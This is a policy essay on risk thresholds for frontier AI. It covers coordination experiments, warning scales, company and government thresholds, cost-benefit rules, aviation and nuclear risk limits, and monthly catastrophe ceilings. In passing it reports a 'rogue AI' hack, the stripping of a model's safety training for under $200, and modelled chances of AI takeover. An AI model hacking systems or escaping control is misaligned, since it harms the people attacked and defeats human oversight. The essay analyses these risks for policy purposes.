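Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted this sudden change. Suppose everyone else contributes enough to be safe, and one player considers keeping her last expensive chip. She would save €1 but lose the €0.05 she would have earned by contributing it, a gain of €0.95. If the range is ten chips wide, keeping the chip raises the chance of a catastrophe, which would cost her €15, by ten percentage points. That is an expected loss of €1.50, so she contributes. If the range is 20 chips wide, the expected loss is €0.75, so she keeps the chip. Her choice changes at a width of 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. For the group as a whole, her chip is well worth contributing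 in both cases.

Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when the danger point is certain, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A player who knows she will lose €15 if one chip is missing needs no other threat to cooperate.

Other experiments broadly support this result, but they show that knowing the danger point isn't always enough to avoid catastrophe. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play a similar game in groups of five. When avoiding catastrophe took half of the players' money, every group that knew the danger point contributed enough. When it took three-quarters, only 64% did. Among groups that knew only a wide range, 80% contributed enough to reach its midpoint at the lower level and 28% at the higher one. A precise warning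 halfway through the game that the danger point was closer than expected made players contribute more, but only 36% of those groups reached the new midpoint.

AI probably poses a harder problem than a wide range of possible thresholds, because nobody knows how likely each threshold is either. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, uncertainty did the most damage when players didn't know how likely each threshold was. Groups did better if some members signalled early that they were willing to contribute.

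### Whether an arbitrary line can serve

A government can define an AI threshold precisely without knowing where the danger begins. If companies know that the threshold is arbitrary, they have little reason to fear that crossing it slightly will cause a catastrophe, so someone has to enforce it.

In the chip game with a range of 100–200, a player who keeps an expensive chip gains €0.95 and adds only €0.15 to her expected loss from catastrophe, for a net gain of €0.80. Players would do better by contributing if the group agreed on a target of 20 chips each and fined them more than €0.80 for each missing chip. The target would let the group tell definitely who had fallen short. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson about enforcement from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which backed its limits with trade restrictions.

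An arbitrary line can be unsafe even if enforcement makes everyone respect it. If the group had agreed on 150 chips in total and everyone had complied, it would still have had a 50% chance of catastrophe. Deciding how cautious the line should be requires a view about where the danger might begin.

Even an unenforced, uncertain danger point may be better than none. A companion paper, Barrett and Dannenberg's *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), reports that groups contributed an average of 49 chips when there was no catastrophe to avoid, 77 when the danger point was somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. The uncertain danger point raised contributions by more than half, though almost never by enough to help.

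These results don't transfer directly to AI. In the game, chips from different players add up, so one player can make up for another who gives too little. But one reckless AI developer might cause a catastrophe even if the others are careful. The students also had identical choices and nothing to win by being first, whereas AI companies compete for a large prize. Both differences probably make coordination on AI harder.

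### Warning scales outside AI

Astronomers, nuclear regulators and the US government have all used public warning scales, with very different results.

Astronomers use the Torino scale to rate asteroids from 0 to 10, based on the probability and energy of an impact. In January 2025 they rated the asteroid 2024 YR4, which is roughly 60 metres wide, a 3 because its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 had passed 1%. Under rules agreed beforehand for that probability, an international network also issued a warning and a group of space agencies began considering their options. The estimate peaked at about 3% in February. Within a week, new observations had almost ruled out an impact, and the rating fell to 0.

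The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale helps officials in different countries describe an accident in the same terms. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. But Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, raised it to 5 six days later and raised it to 7 only in April. Chernobyl is also rated 7, although early estimates put Fukushima's release of radioactive material at only about a tenth of Chernobyl's. The top level has no upper limit, so accidents of very different severity can get the same rating, as they can in an open-ended category of a risk matrix.

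The US colour-coded terror alert, introduced in 2002, had five levels from green to red. Officials never published criteria that an outsider could apply and gave the public little advice beyond staying vigilant. The national level never fell to green or blue, the two lowest, and stayed at yellow from January 2004 until the government withdrew the system in 2011. The replacement alerts describe a particular threat and expire on a set date.

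| | Defined trigger | Attached action | Levels that move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torino scale | Probability and energy of impact | Warning and planning, under separate rules | Up and down with new observations |
| Nuclear event scale | Mainly radiation released, doses and failed safeguards | Informing the public | Revised as facts emerge |
| Colour-coded alert | Officials' judgment | Security measures for agencies, vague advice for the public | Rarely, and never to the lowest levels |

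Three cases are too few to show which feature matters most, and astronomers also had the advantage of a quantity they could keep measuring. But people soon learn nothing from a level that never falls, and they have no reason to pay attention to one that isn't tied to any action.

### Lines for AI

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below them. Governments at the summit also wanted to identify common thresholds. By January 2026, according to Jackson and colleagues, nobody had published an authoritative set that everyone accepted.

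Companies sometimes use the same word to mean different things. Jackson and colleagues compared companies' thresholds for cyberattacks, several of which are labelled "Critical".

| Company | What a "Critical" model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack |
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate attacks on them |
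| Microsoft | Help a low-skilled person exploit major flaws, or help well-resourced experts devise new attacks |
| Magic | Make it at least ten times cheaper for an expert to find new flaws or break critical infrastructure, among other criteria |

A model that helps a moderately skilled attacker but can't carry out attacks on its own might be rated Critical at Amazon but not at OpenAI. A regulator who heard only the label could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged the danger of cyberattacks but had set no threshold for it.

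Governments have drawn lines of their own, and these vary in how much they require.

| Line | What it triggers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations, US executive order of 2023 | Reports to the federal government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| 10^25 operations, EU AI Act | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to assess and reduce it | Has applied since August 2025 |
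| Risk tiers in the EU code of practice | Safeguards that each company specifies | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the Act |
| 10^26 operations, California's SB 53 | Duties to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents | Has applied since January 2026 |

Companies define their own tiers under the EU code, so two signatories can both comply and still disagree about which tier a model belongs in.

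SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no law sets a standard a frontier model must meet before release. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory outside checks and emergency shutdowns. On November 18, his office announced its next steps towards mandatory standards in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Federal opposition could stop any of these measures, because a Justice Department task force is targeting state AI laws, including California's.

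### Why regulators count operations

Regulators like limits on computing power because they can check them. A common rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which puts it above the EU's limit and below California's. An auditor can compare this with the hardware. If 15,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, run at 40% of capacity for 70 days, they also perform about 3.6 × 10^25. A developer can do the same sum before training starts, while it still has time to prepare safeguards. No test of a finished model's abilities can give such early notice.

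Training compute is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less of it. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations by using 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and 3.7 × 10^24 after three. The last model would be as capable as the original but fall below both limits.

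A model's danger can also change with almost no further training. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) cite researchers who removed the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model using less than $200 of computing power. Toh and Jain conclude that computing power should set the minimum for how strictly regulators treat a model, and that tests of dangerous abilities should count for more at the frontier. This approach seems right, because a computing-power threshold can identify which developers must run tests, and the tests can determine which safeguards they need.

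### What common lines cost

Any threshold that triggers a burden gives people a reason to stay just below it. A company could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and make up the difference by having the model reason for longer during use. Thresholds that companies set themselves can be gamed less visibly, since companies usually judge their own models. Measurable limits are harder to fudge but easier to engineer around, so regulators are better off using both kinds of threshold.

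People may also assume that whatever falls below a threshold is safe. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not apply to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. One likely reason is that the law counts loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a break-in to a computer system may cause neither. An official who counted only the incidents that companies had to report would have missed this hack, which was one of the clearest warnings of the year.

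Lock-in is harder to avoid, because wider adoption makes a line both more useful and harder to change. Williams and Freund note that the companies' frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds Illinois to the states with such laws. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve co-authors expect California's choices in carrying out its law to matter worldwide. A definition that one company drafted for its own use could therefore end up in several legal systems.

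The European Commission can amend the 10^25 limit, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. But each revision invites lobbying, and Schelling's account of focal points suggests that a line people have moved once is easier to move again. A government could reduce both problems by fixing the rule for revisions in advance. For example, it could lower a computing limit each year to match measured gains in efficiency. This would keep the limit tied to roughly the same level of ability, but it would also cover more and more small developers. The government would then have to decide whether that level of ability was still worth regulating once hundreds of companies could reach it.

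## When an estimate changes a decision

Safety measures usually cost money or delay something useful, so a government has to decide whether a measure reduces risk enough to justify these drawbacks. It needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is high enough to make the measure worthwhile, and it may not need an accurate estimate to tell.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs C and removes a fraction f of a risk that has probability p and would cause a loss L. The measure lowers the expected loss from pL by fpL, so it is worth taking when fpL is greater than C. That means

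p > C/(fL)

The table applies the rule to a hypothetical measure that removes 10% of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The catastrophe is assumed to cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world's annual economic output. The probabilities are the median forecasts of extinction from the 2022 tournament, 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts.

| Cost of the measure | Break-even probability | At 0.38% | At 3% |
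|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| $100 billion | 1% | Don't act | Act |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Don't act | Don't act |

The two groups would make different decisions only about the $100 billion measure. They could agree to fund the cheaper measure and reject the more expensive one without settling which forecast is better.

### What better information is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect to do by learning something before she chooses. Suppose an official thinks the estimates of 0.38% and 3% are equally likely to be right, which makes her overall probability 1.69%. The $100 billion measure would reduce the expected loss by $169 billion, so she should take it, for an expected gain of $69 billion.

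If she could learn from a study which figure was right, she would act only if the figure was 3%. She would gain $200 billion in that case and nothing in the other, an average of $100 billion. That is $31 billion more than she can expect without the study, so the study is worth up to $31 billion to her. The study is worth nothing for the $10 billion and $1 trillion measures, because she would make the same choice whatever the result.

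Real studies are sometimes wrong, which can sharply reduce their value. A study with an 80% chance of identifying the right figure would be worth $4.8 billion, but one with a 75% chance would be worth nothing, because she would act whatever it found. Even if it pointed to the low figure, her probability would fall only to about 1.04%, which is still above the break-even point.

### Where the rule strains

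A loss of $100 trillion leaves out most of what people fear about extinction. If an analyst values each of 8 billion lives at $1 million, the loss is $8 quadrillion, and even the $1 trillion measure breaks even at 0.125%, so it is now worthwhile under both forecasts. If she also counts future generations, the loss can become so large that a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it justifies almost any expense.

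The same reasoning can support opposite policies. Someone could claim a one-in-a-billion chance that slowing AI would prevent a discovery that saves humanity, and the decision would depend on which of two tiny, guessed probabilities was larger. A government could ignore all probabilities below some cutoff, but the cutoff would be arbitrary, and anyone could get under it by dividing a risk into enough small parts.

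The fraction f is often less certain than p, and an error in it matters just as much. If the $100 billion measure removes 1% of the risk, the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10%, and neither forecast justifies the measure. If it removes 50%, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, and both forecasts justify it. Finding out how well the measure works could therefore settle the dispute even if nobody changed their forecast.

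Some measures also create risks. A pause by careful companies, for example, might let a reckless one take the lead. If a measure adds a new risk of the same loss with probability q, the condition becomes

p > (C/L + q)/f

An added risk of only 0.1% would double the break-even probability of the $100 billion measure, from 1% to 2%.

### Options that hold up across estimates

Analysts use robust decision-making when people can't agree on the probabilities. They test each option against many plausible estimates and look for an option that does acceptably under all of them, even if it is rarely the best.

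In this made-up example, the possible loss is again $100 trillion. A small programme costs $10 billion and removes 5% of the risk, and a large one costs $400 billion and removes 20%. The table shows the expected gain or loss from each option in billions of dollars.

| Probability of catastrophe | Do nothing | Small programme | Large programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | −9.5 | −398 |
| 0.38% | 0 | +9 | −324 |
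| 3% | 0 | +140 | +200 |
| **Largest shortfall from the best option** | 200 | 60 | 398 |

Across the estimates in the table, the small programme is the most robust, because it is never more than $60 billion worse than the best option. If the analyst adds a row for 10%, the large programme gains $1.6 trillion there and the small one only $490 billion. The small programme's largest shortfall is then $1.11 trillion, and the large programme is the more robust of the two.

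The method therefore requires people to agree on which probabilities are plausible rather than on which one is right. That is often easier, but the answer can still decide the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that policies should help even if the risk is negligible would rule out both programmes, since both lose money at a probability of 0.01%.

A government can also put off the expensive part of a policy. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* favours some preparation now, despite substantial uncertainty. To slow AI, if that became necessary, the government would specify the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and press companies to change course only if they crossed it. This approach limits the cost if the danger turns out to be small, but fails if the danger appears too quickly for anyone to respond.

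### How likely an estimate is to change

Two people can give the same probability but have different reasons to wait for more information before deciding. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes a probability from three kinds of confidence in it: how much reliable evidence supports it, how widely reasonable people could disagree about it, and how likely it is to change with new information. A pollster who has studied an election closely and a visitor who has just heard of it might both give a candidate a 50% chance, but an afternoon's reading would probably change only the visitor's estimate.

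This difference matters a great deal to someone who can wait, but not to someone who has to choose today and cares only about expected losses. In autumn 2010, intelligence officials told President Obama that Osama bin Laden might be living in a compound in Pakistan, and he asked them to find out more. By spring they had run out of practical ways to do so. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director at 60%. Further delay would mainly have given the occupants time to leave, and Obama ordered the raid.

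In 2007, analysts were almost certain that a reactor in Syria was part of a weapons programme, but they had found no other parts of the programme, so they reported "low confidence". The reactor was years away from producing weapons-grade material, and the analysts could keep studying it. President Bush decided not to attack, although his analysts were more certain than Obama's would be. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

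Friedman and Zeckhauser also gave 223 national security professionals imaginary decisions, such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. When the analysts in the scenario mostly agreed and did not expect to change their assessment, participants' average willingness to delay the decision was 4.31 on a seven-point scale. It rose to 5.19 when the analysts thought new information could change their assessment, but also to 5.01 when the analysts disagreed and expected to learn little more. Waiting for information that won't come has no value, though officials may reasonably want time to resolve a disagreement before defending a decision in public.

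Estimates of extinction from AI rest on little evidence, differ widely and may be slow to change. The adversarial collaboration suggested that short-term events may do little to narrow the disagreement between worried forecasters and sceptics, so an official who waits for them to agree may wait for decades. She can expect to learn much sooner whether a particular safeguard works.

### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

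A risk threshold states in advance which probability of a given harm is too high. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours came from accident records. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance for European aircraft makers, there had been about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. That made one per ten million hours a reasonable limit for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the last step, which assumes that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident:

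10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The figure of 100 is a round assumption, so even this limit is partly a judgment.

Manufacturers cannot use test flights to show that they meet the limit. Murray and colleagues calculate that one aircraft would have to fly for 114,155 years to log a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of components. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit. But if 1% of the failures in one system also disable the other, the chance is about one in ten million, or 100 times the limit.

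The calculations also depend on assumptions about people. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would react quickly to a malfunction in the plane's flight-control software. Crews failed to regain control in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. Congress then passed a law that led to new guidance in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which emphasises that manufacturers should document pilots' response times.

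The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't require a probability for some emergency evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine one. Manufacturers have to include particular design features or demonstrate the equipment's reliability instead. AI regulators could do the same for dangers that nobody can quantify, provided they know which features help.

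*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that, for nuclear plants, the UK treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries that use two limits require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

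The NRC, which regulates US nuclear power, aims to keep a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from a reactor accident to at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. This goal is a policy, not a regulation. The NRC also aims to limit reactor core damage to at most once in 10,000 reactor-years.

Nuclear engineers can draw on decades of records of failed pumps, valves and generators, and accidents have supported some of their calculations and cast doubt on others. A 1975 study of US reactors identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and the Three Mile Island accident four years later involved both. At Fukushima in 2011, however, one tsunami disabled backup power for several reactors at once. By the end of that year, five commercial reactors worldwide had melted down in about 14,500 reactor-years, or one in 2,900. That rate is more than three times the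 US goal, although the comparison is rough because reactors and rules differ between countries.

Despite long experience, people still disagree about how much risk to accept. According to Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

### Using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds

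Koessler and colleagues want to use risk thresholds for AI, but they don't think risk estimates are reliable enough to be the basis for deciding whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies first define how much risk is acceptable, then use models of how harm could happen to find the abilities that would push risk above that limit. Those abilities would become capability thresholds, and companies would base their decisions mainly on them.

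Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 0.1% chance a year that attackers use a model to cause a large outbreak, and expects 20 capable groups a year to get past the safeguards. Each group's chance of success can then be at most about 0.005%. The capability threshold is the level of model ability that would give a group that chance. If better safeguards let only two groups through, the permitted chance rises to 0.05%, which raises the threshold. A tenfold error in the expected number of groups would shift the threshold just as much.

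This approach lets a regulator hold cyberattacks and biological weapons to the same standard of expected harm. It also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate first and then decide that the risk is acceptable. But the company then has a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate. Each assessor would have to assume that the earlier steps had succeeded, or they would repeat the mistake of treating related steps as independent.

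A company could also weaken a limit by splitting the risk into parts and applying the full limit to each. US regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic gas and blast, and replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. Allowing 100 in a million for each would have roughly tripled the permitted risk. The baseline also matters, because if each AI company measures only the risk it adds to that from its competitors' expected systems, all of them may seem to add little while the total becomes intolerable.

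Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set these limits. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally wanted several parties to set them, rather than companies or governments alone. In *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute finds that leading companies' frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, and urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative ones with figures linked to risk.

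*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes regulation triggered by forecasts. Outside evaluators built from frontier AI models would read every leading developer's code and research notes, then forecast specific events over one to 12 months, such as a biological disaster if a model is deployed. These forecasts are easier to check than a forecast for 2100. But if a high forecast stops a deployment, nobody will learn whether it was right.

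### A monthly ceiling on catastrophe

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could limit each leading company to about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors. The limit would apply while AI advances from fully automating coding to outperforming top experts at nearly every mental task. In the paper's hypothetical example, this advance takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover, which regulation could cut to about 40%.

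The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its 1% limit is enormously high compared with aviation's one in a billion. Aviation regulators started from an accident rate that they did not want new aircraft to exceed. The AI Futures Project started from what it thought the United States could achieve alone without falling behind China, so its threshold doesn't show that anyone finds a 1% risk acceptable.

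A monthly limit also doesn't determine the total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or 42%. If the limit lengthened development to 30 months and they still used their full allowance, the chance would be 60%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could guarantee a monthly ceiling on risk and also limit the delay, so that a rival doesn't catch up. In its economic model, which uses the AI Futures Project's judgments, development is allowed to take at most 12 months longer than the original 18. Without safety research, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous per month as the ceiling allows. Research would have to halve the danger about 5.8 times, since 2^5.8 is about 57. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would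 take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total.

That fits within the 30 months available. But if safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take about 34 months, and no policy could keep both promises. Keeping both requires research to be at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes.

Gan finds a policy that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes its original development path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% of the assumed productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% in the original full-speed scenario, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the government could rule out productivity below the assumed level, a different policy would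 still limit the chance to 8%, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

Slowing development can raise the chance of catastrophe in this model. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that cuts the share of computing power used for development from 50% to 7.7% raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early systems are still fairly safe and the company later has more computing power to get through the dangerous stages faster. That benefit could disappear if faster progress is itself much more dangerous.

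Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms, and the model assumes that assessors can measure the monthly risk. But the minimum productivity levels stayed the same when Gan repeated the calculation with 25%, 10% and 5% instead of 75%, lowering the ceiling in proportion. For a government considering such a ceiling, evidence about how much safety research reduces the danger could therefore be more useful than a better forecast of catastrophe.
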